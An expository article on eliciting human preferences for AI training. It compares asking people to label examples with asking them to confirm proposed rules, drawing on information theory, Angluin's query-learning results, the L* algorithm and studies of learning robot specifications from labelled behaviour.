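# Eliciting human preferences for AI training: labelled examples versus confirmed rules

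## Two ways to ask a person what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. AI developers use the answers to train models. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which scores replies roughly as those people would, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers also write a constitution, a list of principles they use to judge or train a model, and someone has to decide which principles to include.

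A label question, such as "Is this answer acceptable?" or "Which of these two answers is better?", is about one concrete example. A confirmation question, such as "Do you want a warning on every medical answer?", is about whether a proposed rule, or part of one, is right. Theorists have distinguished the two since at least 1988, when the computer scientist Dana Angluin compared several types of query that a learning program might make. A single yes to a rule could settle thousands of cases, but the value of asking depends on how likely the rule was to be right before the question was asked, and on how far the yes can be trusted.

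The choice matters because human answers are expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up one minute of recorded speech takes ten minutes for words and nearly seven hours for individual sounds. Judging a chatbot's replies is quicker, but developers need many judgments. Lambert, in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, with a smaller contract at about $500,000. Language models can now do much of the judging far more cheaply. Lambert reports that academic work finds their preference data about as good as human data, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

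Active learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to learn from fewer answers. The learner, the program that has to infer the rule, chooses each question based on the answers so far. In a demonstration by Settles, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points out of 400 sorted the rest with 70% accuracy. With 30 points chosen because the classifier was least sure of them, it reached 90%. The gain was smaller on real text. After 30 labels on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, accuracy was 81% with chosen questions and 73% with random ones. For comparisons between two items, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, puts the possible saving at 80% of the annotation cost. Respondents' time can also be the limit, as in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), where clinicians compare two possible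 treatment outcomes at a time and only have time for a limited number of comparisons.

A question is useful only if people can answer it. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a learning system generated handwritten characters for people to identify, but many were hybrids that matched no real symbol. Applied systems more often choose from a pool of real examples. A proposed rule can fail similarly if the person cannot picture which cases it covers.

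### Four topics, sixteen rules

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to add a warning ("check this with a professional") to some answers, and the learner doesn't know which of four topics need it: medicines, legal disputes, investments and electrical repairs. Each topic either needs the warning or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 candidate rules, meaning rules that the learner still considers possible. The person in charge has one of them in mind.

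A label question shows her an answer about medicines and asks whether it needs a warning. If she says yes, the eight rules that leave medicines without a warning drop out. The eight that remain form the version space, the set of candidate rules consistent with all her labels so far. A label on legal disputes then cuts the version space to four rules, a label on investments to two, and a label on electrical repairs to one.

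Information theory measures this progress in bits, where one bit is a halving. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), a study of people testing a machine that either came on or stayed off, scored each test as log₂(N before / N after), with N the number of rules still standing. That score is available only once the answer is in. To choose a question beforehand, the learner needs an average over the answers it might get, and this average is the expected information gain: how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. When all rules are equally likely and all answers are true, it depends only on the fraction p of rules under which the answer would be yes:

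h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy h peaks at 1 bit when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to finding the faulty gate in an electrical circuit, where the best test rules out about half of the possible locations.

Each label question in the warning example splits the rules evenly, so each is worth 1 bit, and four of them supply the 4 bits that picking one rule out of sixteen requires. Now take a confirmation question: "Should the warning go on medicines and investments, and on nothing else?" Only one rule in sixteen makes the answer yes, and h(1/16) is 0.34 bits. A yes would be worth all 4 bits, but fifteen times in sixteen the answer is no, which strikes out a single rule and yields 0.09 bits. A learner that worked down the list, proposing one whole rule after another, would need 8.4 questions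 on average. (The right rule turns up after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15 questions; if it is last on the list, 15 refusals identify it without a sixteenth question.)

In most real cases, the rules are not equally likely. The company may have a similar product whose rule it can copy, or a regulator's guidance to go by. If the rule "medicines and investments only" has a probability of 1/2 and the remaining fifteen share the other half evenly, at 1/30 each, the confirmation question is an even bet and gives 1 bit. The label question on medicines becomes less informative because its answer is easier to guess. The favoured rule and seven of the others call for a warning there, so the chance of a yes is 1/2 + 7/30, or 73%, and h(0.73) is 0.84 bits.

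Using labels alone still takes four questions. Asking the person to confirm the leading rule first takes one question half of the time and otherwise leaves fifteen rules to distinguish with labels, for an average of just under three questions. If the person answers truthfully, asking for confirmation gives more bits than asking for a label once the leading rule's probability exceeds 8/23, or about 35%.

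Asking about rules has a larger advantage over asking for labels when the possible rules differ only in rare exceptions. For example, a person's rule might cover a thousand topics, with a probability of 1/2 that it requires a warning on all of them and a probability of 1/2 that it exempts exactly one, each equally likely. A label on any one topic will almost certainly be "yes, warn", so it provides only about 0.006 bits of information on average. Asking whether the rule has any exceptions provides 1 bit.

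These figures count bits per question, but the company pays for a person's time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed volunteers judging the sentiment of words. A plain label took 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, and ranking four words and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3. They then tested the learning on simulated respondents, programs built from crowdsourced ratings that answer in place of a person. To reach 75% accuracy, the learner needed 1,310 plain labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. That is about 95 minutes of answering for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings, so picks were fastest even though rankings needed the fewest questions. They propose choosing questions by bits per second. On that measure, the confirmation question loses its lead of 1 bit to 0.84 if the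 rule takes a fifth longer to read and judge than the example, which is less than one second at these speeds.

### Wrong answers

The person has answered truthfully so far. Real people slip, and the formula needs a second term:

expected information gain = h(P(yes)) − the average, over the candidate rules, of h(P(yes | rule))

P(yes | rule) is the chance of a yes if that rule is the one the person wants. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the learner already had the right rule, so it measures noise. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the formula in this form for comparisons and recommends looking for questions where the model is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

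If the favoured rule still has probability 1/2 but the person gets 10% of labels wrong, the chance of hearing a yes on medicines becomes 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.69, which has an entropy of 0.90 bits. Of that, h(0.1) = 0.47 bits is noise, so the label question gives 0.43 bits, about half of what it gives without errors.

Confirmation questions have their own kind of error, measured by the false-yes rate, which is how often a person confirms a rule that is not what they want. They may agree out of politeness or haste, or because the rule sounds sensible and they can't think of an exception. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with what is put to them. Suppose the proposed rule has a 50% chance of being right, and the person always accepts a right rule but also accepts a wrong one 30% of the time. The chance of a yes is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the gain is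 h(0.65) − 0.5 × h(0.3) = 0.93 − 0.44 = 0.49 bits. At a false-yes rate of 50%, the gain falls to 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

The two kinds of question are equally informative, at 0.43 bits each, when the false-yes rate is just under 37%. A designer who expects a lower rate should propose the rule, and one who expects a higher rate should ask about examples. This crossover depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If labels are free of error, it falls to about 6%. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, there is no crossover, because a label with a 10% chance of error is worth 0.53 bits and a confirmation question is worth at most 0.34. In other cases, a designer still needs to estimate how probable the leading rule is, how often people mislabel examples, and how often they agree to rules they do not want. Designers tend to have some idea of the labelling error rate, but the false-yes rate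 is harder to estimate because it requires an independent way of finding out what the person wanted.

Under these assumptions, a no rules out the favoured rule, because people always say yes to the right one. A yes is weaker evidence, because people sometimes say yes to wrong rules too. If they do so 30% of the time, a yes raises the probability of the favoured rule from 50% to 77%, and if they do so 50% of the time, only to 67%.

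Asking a question again can correct a person's errors if each one is an independent slip. With a 10% error rate, asking about each of the four topics once gets all four labels right 66% of the time. Asking about each topic three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 89%, but requires twelve questions. Three independent yeses to the proposed rule would raise the probability that it is correct from 50% to 97%, even with a 30% false-yes rate. Repetition does not remove a persistent error, which returns whenever the same question is asked. For example, a person who misunderstands what counts as an investment will make the same mistake again. With persistent errors, the chance of getting all four labels right stays at 66% however often the learner repeats the questions.

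The theory of active learning was slow to account for this. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) showed that generalized binary search, which always splits the candidates as evenly as possible, is near-optimal when answers are true but can do very badly when they are not. It also gave a replacement with a performance guarantee. Earlier guarantees assumed independent errors and repeatable questions, which *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts with persistent noise, where the same question always gets the same answer. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) still described persistent noise as much less understood, except in some simple settings.

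Language models that stand in for human judges bring back the problem in a new form, since a judge with a consistent bias makes the same mistake every time. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing questions carefully can make matters worse, because a comparison that looks highly informative may be informative about the judge's bias and less so about what people prefer. Their method discounts the information about bias before it picks a comparison. To do this it must first estimate the bias, and they show that a poor estimate can turn the method's advantage into a loss.

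### What a yes to a rule can mean

In the arithmetic above, yes meant "exactly right", but people use the word more loosely. Someone who hears "warn on medicines and investments" and says yes may mean that the rule is mostly right and good enough for now. Or they may mean that those two topics certainly need a warning, and perhaps others do too. Each meaning leaves a different version space.

| What the person means by yes | Rules left out of 16 | Expected information, all rules equally likely |
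|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 0.34 bits |
| Mostly right (correct on at least three of the four topics) | 5 | 0.90 bits |
| Necessary (these topics need a warning, others may) | 4 | 0.81 bits |

The looser meanings of "yes" carry more information on average, because a loose yes is much more likely than an exact one and the answer is therefore harder to predict. Errors arise when the person means one thing and the learner assumes another. If she meant "necessary" and the learner records "exact", it discards three rules that she had left open, and if all four are equally likely, it settles on the wrong one three times in four. The company's chatbot then omits warnings she wanted on legal or electrical answers, although she remembers approving the rule. Recording "mostly right" as "exact" produces a wrong rule four times in five, but that rule is wrong on at most one topic.

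Careful designers ask separately whether each item on a list is right and whether the list is complete. *RepoMAS* (2026), a study of AI agents working on tasks whose requirements arrive in stages, had five graduate students review lists of requirements that others had drawn up. They judged whether the task needed each requirement, and then whether the list as a whole was sufficiently complete. They found 477 of 500 requirements valid, but they could not have learned from that figure alone whether anything was missing. Similarly, a company that asks people only "Do you agree with this principle?" cannot tell from their answers whether it has left out other principles.

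### When the wanted rule is not on the list

An invented dialogue from an online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, gives a simple example of elimination by labels. An AI has four candidate rules: cancer is good, cancer is bad, healthy life years are good, and healthy life years are bad. (Health economists measure these in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.) The AI asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the programmer says yes. This leaves "cancer is bad" and "healthy life years are good". The AI then asks whether killing everyone is good. Under "cancer is bad" the answer would be yes, because a world without people has no cancer. The programmer says no, which leaves only "healthy life years are good".

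Two questions were enough because the four candidate rules split evenly and because they included the rule the person wanted. The second condition is an assumption called realizability. If it holds and no wrong answer eliminates the right rule, the learner either finds that rule or is left with several and can report that it is uncertain.

Suppose instead that the programmer wants more healthy life years but never by treating patients against their will. Both answers are the same as before, so the learner arrives at "healthy life years are good." Only one candidate remains and it predicts every answer, so by the formula every further question is worth 0 bits, including the one that would expose the mistake. If the learner puts the surviving rule to the programmer ("Are more healthy life years always better, however one gets them?"), he has a reason to object, perhaps by mentioning a patient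 who refuses surgery. That patient is a counterexample, a case the proposed rule gets wrong. A label question about such a patient would have worked equally well, but nothing in the learner's list would have led it to ask one.

A language model can propose candidate rules without being limited to a fixed list. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) tested this on a game in which a learner had to find a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100 by asking whether particular numbers fitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules as short programs, and the answers came from the hidden rule itself. Choosing questions by expected information gain helped with compound rules, finding "multiples of 3 or 7" in 8 questions, against 13 for random questions. On simple rules it was often worse than random, needing 7 questions for "multiples of 4" where random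 questions needed 2. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this to informative questions eliminating most of the current candidates, after which the language model often wrote replacements that were invalid or too specific. In the "multiples of 4" run, the learner gave "powers of 2" a probability of 1.00 for three rounds, until it asked about 36. No method of choosing questions found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2", two of the twelve rules, within the limit of 50 questions. Chari and Pattanaik conclude that good questions cannot recover a rule that the generator almost never proposes.

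## Angluin's learner: questions about examples and about the whole rule

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's list of candidate rules includes the right one. The learner questions a teacher who knows the right rule and always answers truthfully. Few people fit that description, but these assumptions make it possible to prove how many questions a learner needs.

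In her model a rule is the set of cases it covers, so the rule for the company's chatbot is the set of all answers that need a warning. Angluin defined six kinds of query about such a set. Each of them corresponds to a question one could put to a person:

| Query | Question to the person in charge | What she must supply with a no |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | "Does this answer about sleeping pills need a warning?" | Nothing more |
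| Equivalence | "Should the warning go on medicines and investments, and on nothing else?" | Any answer that the proposed rule treats wrongly |
| Subset | "Does every answer about medicines or investments need a warning?" | An answer on those topics that needs none |
| Superset | "Are medicines and investments the only topics that ever need a warning?" | An answer on another topic that needs one |
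| Disjointness | "Are answers about cooking always fine without a warning?" | A cooking answer that needs one |
| Exhaustiveness | "Does everything except cooking need a warning?" | An answer on another topic that needs none |

A membership query is a request for the label of one example. An equivalence query is a request to confirm a whole rule, and the other four types are requests to confirm part of one. Someone who answers yes to both the subset and the superset question has in effect confirmed the whole rule. The student reviewers in *RepoMAS* answered both kinds of question about their lists of requirements.

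When the learner proposes a wrong rule in this model, the teacher must give a counterexample as well as saying no. Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the learner must work out when one hand beats another. Suppose it proposes that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which is a loss but fits the rule, or with a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, which is a win but doesn't fit it. A learning method counts as successful only if it works whichever counterexample she picks.

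A no to a whole rule is much more informative when it comes with a counterexample. In the 16-rule example, a plain no gave 0.09 bits, whereas a no with a counterexample settles one topic and halves the list of possible rules.

### Trying the rules one by one

Some counterexamples help less. Suppose a company has 1,000 topics and exactly one needs a warning. The candidate rules are "only topic 1", "only topic 2" and so on. The learner proposes "only topic 17", and the teacher answers, "No, topic 17 doesn't need one." This counterexample is valid but removes only one candidate.

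Angluin proved that no choice of questions avoids this. Her proof uses a teacher who has not settled on a topic and keeps a list of those still possible. If the learner asks for a label on a topic, the teacher says no and crosses it off. If the learner asks her to confirm that a topic is the only one, she says no, gives that topic as the counterexample, and crosses it off. Her answers are consistent with every topic still on the list, so the learner cannot know which one is right until a single topic remains. Each question removes at most one topic, so the learner may need 999 questions, or N − 1 for a list of N rules. Angluin's version uses strings of n binary digits, for which the number is 2ⁿ − 1, or more than a million when n is 20.

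The same bound holds for any list in which every two rules overlap in exactly the same cases, as long as the overlap is not itself a rule on the list. The learner must also be limited to proposing rules on the list and have no superset, disjointness or exhaustiveness queries. The 1,000 rules have no cases in common, so their overlap is the rule "no topic needs a warning", which is not on the list. With a superset query, the learner would need only one question for the 1,000 topics. If it asks "Is topic 17 the only one that could need a warning?", the only possible counterexample is the topic that does need one. But *Queries and Concept Learning* also describes an artificial list of N rules that takes N − 1 questions even with all six kinds of query.

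The teacher in the proof is an opponent who reveals as little as possible, but an ordinary person could do the same without meaning to. The obvious reply to "Is it only topic 17?" is "No, not 17", because the question has drawn her attention to topic 17.

### Proposing what most candidates agree on

The learner can find the rule with far fewer proposals if it may propose one that is not on its list. Angluin describes a majority vote, in which the learner proposes a rule that covers a case whenever more than half of the remaining candidates do. If the teacher rejects this rule, her counterexample is a case that the majority got wrong, so the learner can drop at least half of the candidates. With N candidates, about log₂ N proposals are enough, or at most ten for 1,000 topics.

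In this example the learner needs only one proposal. Each topic needs a warning under just one of the 1,000 rules, so the learner follows the majority and proposes that no topic needs a warning. The teacher can refute this only by naming the topic that does, which identifies the rule.

Listing every candidate to take the vote is often impractical, but Angluin showed that a simple procedure gives the same result for some kinds of rule. One kind demands several features at once, such as "warn if the answer names a drug and gives a dose". If there are ten features that an answer can have or lack, the learner first proposes a rule with all twenty conditions ("names a drug", "does not name a drug" and so on), which no answer can meet. The teacher rejects it and supplies an answer that does need a warning, and the learner deletes the ten conditions that this answer fails. Each later counterexample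 removes at least one more condition, so the learner needs at most 12 proposals. If the teacher gave only labels and yes-or-no confirmations, without counterexamples, the learner would need at least 1,023 questions in the worst case.

A majority vote can also produce something that makes no sense as a rule. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning a ranking. Suppose the remaining candidates are the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority view is circular. A person could not confirm this as her ranking, and Braverman and colleagues expect users to reject it as a hallucination.

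They therefore keep Angluin's requirement that the learner propose only rules on its list, but weaken the opponent by drawing counterexamples at random. With the 1,000 topics, a random counterexample to a wrong proposal must come from either the proposed topic or the right one. The learner thus has an even chance of finding the answer each time, and needs only a few proposals on average. For any list of N rules, the expected number of proposals grows at most in proportion to log N. The proof works because the proposed rule and the right rule disagree on every counterexample, so they cannot both agree with the majority of the rules still on the list. The learner can therefore choose its proposals so that each counterexample has at least an even chance of halving the list.

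The theorem doesn't require random counterexamples, only that the teacher would choose the same counterexample if the proposed rule and the right rule were swapped. A teacher who always mentions the simplest case on which the two rules disagree meets this condition. A teacher who always answers "No, not 17" does not, because she would name the other topic after the swap.

### Labels and confirmation working together

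Angluin's best-known algorithm, L\* (1987), uses both kinds of question to learn regular languages. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one item at a time. Many rules about conversations have this form, because what should happen next depends on what has happened so far.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to hand a conversation to a human employee once the customer has complained twice in a row. The learner does not know this rule. It sees only whether each message is a complaint, and it can ask whether a human should have taken over by the end of a given conversation. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a form of L\* in which the learner keeps the answers in a table.

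The learner first gets labels for an empty conversation, a single complaint and a single message of another kind. All three labels are no, so it builds a machine with one state and proposes the rule "never hand over". The person rejects this rule and gives a counterexample, a conversation of two complaints.

The learner adds this conversation, and the single complaint that leads up to it, to the table. It then asks what happens if one more message follows, which takes three new labels. A complaint followed by another message gets a no. Three complaints get a yes, and so do two complaints followed by another message. Now the learner can see that its one state was too few. The empty conversation and the single complaint both had the label no, but after one further complaint the first is still a no and the second becomes a yes. So it adds a column for "and then one more complaint", which takes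 four more labels:

| Conversation so far | Human by now? | Human after one more complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | no |
| Complaint | no | yes |
| Complaint, complaint | yes | yes |
| Other | no | no |
| Complaint, other | no | no |
| Complaint, complaint, complaint | yes | yes |
| Complaint, complaint, other | yes | yes |

The rows contain three different pairs of answers, and the learner makes each pair a state. "No, no" means no complaint is pending, "no, yes" means the last message was a complaint, and "yes, yes" means a human has taken over. The table also gives the moves between states. For example, "complaint, other" has the same answers as the empty conversation, so any other message cancels a pending complaint. The learner proposes this machine, and the person says yes.

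The run took ten labels and two confirmation questions. The learner built most of the machine from the labels, but after the first three it had a rule that fitted every label so far and no reason to ask for more. The first confirmation question produced the conversation that showed what the rule was missing. The second confirmed the revised rule, so the learner could stop.

For larger rules, labels make up nearly all of the questions. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives limits for a slightly different version of L\*. Learning a machine with m states takes at most m proposals, m log₂ n labels to analyse counterexamples of up to n items, and m²(1 + s) labels to fill in the table, where s is the number of kinds of item. With 50 states, two kinds of message and counterexamples of up to 100 messages,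 the limits are 50 proposals and about 7,800 labels.

Neither kind of question alone is enough to learn every rule efficiently. A rule that applies only to one exact sequence of 20 messages needs a machine of 22 states, but a learner with only label questions may have to try more than a million sequences, like someone guessing a password. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, showed that confirmation questions alone also fail. For some sets of possible machines, the teacher can answer any proposal with a counterexample on which nearly all the other machines already disagree with the proposal. The counterexample therefore rules out very few of them, and the learner cannot find the right one in a reasonable number of steps.

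Hsiung and colleagues replaced the label questions in L\* with questions about which of two sequences is better. The learner's table then records only which entries are equal and which are larger, and a constraint solver finds values that fit. The researchers tested the method on 14 tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail in an office, from two simulated worlds. With exact equivalence answers, it found the right machine every time. Programs gave all the answers, including the correct value for each counterexample, so the experiments do not show whether people could do the same.

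### Random labels in place of a confirmation

Angluin doubted that an expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested a substitute. The learner draws cases at random, asks for a label on each and checks its proposed rule against them. If a label contradicts the rule, the learner treats that case as the counterexample. If none does, it treats the rule as confirmed. For the k-th proposal, the number of cases to draw is

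q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2), rounded up,

where ε is the share of errors one is willing to accept in the final rule, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule than that.

If a rule is wrong in more than a share ε of cases, the probability that a random case doesn't expose the error is below 1 − ε, and the probability that none of q cases does is below (1 − ε)^q. With q set by the formula, this second probability is less than δ/2ᵏ for the kth proposal. The risks over all proposals then add up to less than δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

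With ε and δ both at 5%, the first proposal needs 74 labels and the second 88. The two confirmation questions in the conversation example would become at most 162 label questions. If the company accepts an error rate of at most 1%, the maximum rises to 808.

The company also loses the guarantee that the rule is exactly right. It is guaranteed only that errors are rare among cases like those sampled, and rare errors may be the ones that matter. Suppose a person wants warnings on 999 of 1,000 equally common topics, and the learner proposes warnings on all of them. The proposal is wrong in 0.1% of cases. A test with 369 random labels, enough for a first proposal at ε = 1%, has only a 31% chance of including the exempt topic. Setting ε to 0.1% would take 3,689 labels, whereas one confirmation question could be enough.

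Where small errors are acceptable, a learner can need far fewer random labels than it would need confirmations to learn the rule exactly. When the rule is a single string of n binary digits, Angluin showed that the number of random labels needed grows only in proportion to n, while exact learning by equivalence queries takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 proposals. Random labels are enough because the right string soon turns up in the sample if it is common, and getting it wrong causes few errors if it is rare.

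### What the teacher has to be able to do

To answer an equivalence query as the model requires, a person must know her own rule, understand the proposed one, compare the two over every possible case and, if they differ, give a case that shows the difference. She must also make no mistakes. In the conversation example, someone who approved "never hand over" because she couldn't think of an exception would have ended the learning after three labels, and the chatbot would never hand a conversation over to a human.

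A wrong label does less damage if the confirmations can be trusted. Suppose the person mistakenly says that a human should have taken over after a complaint, another message and a second complaint. The learner then proposes handing over after any two complaints, whether or not they are consecutive. If she reads the proposal carefully, she will reject it, and her counterexample may be the conversation she mislabelled.

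In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) proved that finite-state machines remain learnable in polynomial time even when an opponent chooses some labels to be persistently wrong. Polynomial time here means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the rule and the number and length of the mislabelled cases. The proof assumes that every answer to an equivalence query is correct, so it does not cover a teacher who confirms a wrong rule.

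Angluin and colleagues were responding to a 1992 experiment with handwritten characters, in which the learner asked about blurred images midway between a 5 and a 7 and people answered very inconsistently. They note that people are typically inconsistent about where a concept's exact boundary lies. They therefore also studied a teacher who may answer "I don't know", and in one version the final rule could classify those cases either way.

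False counterexamples also slow learning. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) considers a learner that must find a ranking of n items by proposing whole rankings, when up to k of the counterexamples may be false. In the worst case, the number of proposals it needs grows at least in proportion to n log n + nk, so each additional false counterexample the learner must allow for can add a number of proposals proportional to n.

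Selman and Fern, in *Learning First-Order Definite Theories via Object-Based Queries*, argue that these queries are sometimes unnatural for people. They write that nobody expects a human to answer equivalence queries in practice, since that would require fully understanding both the proposed rule and the wanted one. They treat the equivalence query as a theoretical stand-in for a large set of labelled examples, which a program can check against each new proposal. They also object to membership queries, because a learner that makes up its own examples can produce nonsensical ones. They propose asking people which objects in an example matter. A person teaching a program the rules of chess could mark the relevant pieces on the board, so the program could skip many questions in which it removes one piece at a time. They proved that such answers reduce the number of label questions, but did not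 test the method on people.

Angluin had already noted that label questions are not always the easier kind. A system learning to recognise tumours would have to produce realistic simulated X-rays to ask about the features it considers relevant, so a question about a general description might be more reasonable. She also cited Ehud Shapiro's debugging system for the programming language Prolog, in which people come close to answering equivalence queries. The programmer, who knows what the program should do, runs it and reports any wrong result. The system then asks about particular facts, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2], until it finds the faulty line.

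Braverman and colleagues see a similar exchange when a company releases a language model and users flag bad replies. The released model is the proposal, and a flagged reply is the counterexample. No single person has to compare two rules over all cases, because many users each try a few. But users who flag a reply often do not give the right one, and this can increase the number of proposals needed by a factor of about k log k, where k is the number of possible labels for each case. Acceptance here means only that nobody has objected, perhaps because no user has yet met a failure or recognised it. Some later learners, including ones that infer rules for robots, use labels alone, without equivalence queries.

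## Learning a robot's rule from labelled behaviour

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner that infers a rule for a robot's behaviour by showing a person examples of behaviour and asking whether each is acceptable. Sometimes it also asks, in ordinary language, what is wrong. It never asks anyone to approve the whole rule. Roy and Huang dropped such equivalence queries because they do not expect non-experts to judge whether a formula captures exactly what they want.

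Experiments with people support this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things may change over time. Each rule constrained a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it. Those who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

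In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave some participants practice exercises, with or without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the exercises made no significant difference.

These rules are harder to read than "warn on medicines and investments only", and participants judged whether a rule achieved a given goal, not whether it matched their own wishes. But a tendency to say yes is a problem for any learner that relies on people to confirm its rules.

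### A behaviour on which two rules disagree

Roy and Huang write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. A behaviour is a finite sequence of steps, each with a list of the events that happen in it. In their main example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery at some step after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The formula is

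G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

where G means "always", X "at the next step", ¬ "not" and U "until". In words, it is always the case that after a pickup, starting at the next step, there is no further pickup until a delivery happens.

The user cannot write this formula, but she can watch the robot and say whether it did the right thing. Three behaviours are enough to separate her rule from two similar ones:

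| Behaviour | Delivery in the same step or later | Delivery at a later step | Delivery at a later step, no pickup in between | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup, then delivery | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pickup and delivery in the same step | yes | no | no | no |
| Pickup, another pickup, then delivery | yes | yes | no | no |

All three rules allow the behaviour in the top row, so its label does not help choose between them. The middle row eliminates "in the same step or later", and the bottom row eliminates "at a later step".

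The learner looks for such behaviours automatically. It starts from a few labels and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with them. (Size counts events and operators, so the formula above has size 7.) This list is its version space, and the smallest formula on it becomes the current best rule. The learner then takes another formula from the list, a rival, and searches for a behaviour that one of the two allows and the other forbids, trying short behaviours first. The person labels the behaviour it finds, and either label rules out one of the two formulas. The learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if the current best rule is deleted, the rival replaces it. If no behaviour separates the two, they are the same rule written differently, so the learner drops the rival without asking for a label. It stops when no rivals remain.

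In Angluin's model, the teacher has to think of a counterexample herself. Here the learner constructs a behaviour that must be a counterexample to one of two rules, and the person only has to say whether the behaviour is acceptable.

In the robot example, the learner began with the labels in the top two rows. At one point its best rule was "a delivery at a later step" and the rival was the right rule. The two rules disagreed about two pickups followed by a delivery. The user rejected that behaviour, so the right rule became the learner's best. The learner needed 16 labels in total with a hint from the user that a delivery should come after a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

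### How many labels it needs

Suppose the list contains N rules that differ in meaning, and the wanted rule is one of them. Each label on a distinguishing behaviour removes at least one rule and never the wanted one, so the learner needs at most N − 1 labels after its initial sample. This bound equals Angluin's worst case for proposing rules one by one, but in practice most labels remove many rules.

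Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target rules. For 20, the learner could make up any sequence of three kinds of event. The other 16 came from small simulated worlds, including an office, a taxi service and a room with a locked door, where it could show only behaviours possible in that world. A program that knew the target rule answered all the questions. Each run began with ten random behaviours to label. The learner then found every target rule in all five runs, with an average of 6.2 further labels for the first 20 rules and 2.5 for the other 16.

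Longer rules needed more labels, from 10.6 in total for rules of size 2 to 20.9 for rules of size 7. For the size-7 rules, the program generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Finding one rule among 3.9 million different ones would take about 22 answers if each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates. The learner needed slightly fewer, at least partly because many formulas expressed the same rule.

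Choosing the rival so that the label would split the remaining formulas as evenly as possible saved only 3% of the labels on free sequences (15.7 instead of 16.2). One likely reason is that the ten random labels had already removed most of the formulas. Comparing the learner's best rule with every rival mattered much more. When the learner checked only three rivals and stopped if none produced a question, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on free sequences, depending on how it ordered the rivals. It did worst when it tried the most similar rivals first, because these were often the same rule written differently. With the same limit, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds.

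The behaviours possible in a world also limit what the learner can find out. In the taxi world, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" allow the same behaviours, because a delivery requires a pickup. Roy and Huang count learning either rule as a success. The difference would matter if someone later used the rule in a world where a delivery was possible without a pickup.

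### Hints as partial rules

A label can mark behaviour as wrong without identifying the mistake, so Roy and Huang let the learner ask questions such as "Is something required missing?" or "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" If the person says yes, the learner can ask her to state the requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery."

Such a hint confirms part of a rule. A correct hint is true of every acceptable behaviour but may also be true of some unacceptable ones, like a yes to Angluin's superset query or a yes that means "necessary" in the warning example. In the table above, the user's hint corresponds to "delivery in the same step or later", which allows all three behaviours although she accepts only one. Angluin's learner proposes the partial rule, but here the user states it in her own words, so she is less likely to agree to something merely because it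 sounds sensible.

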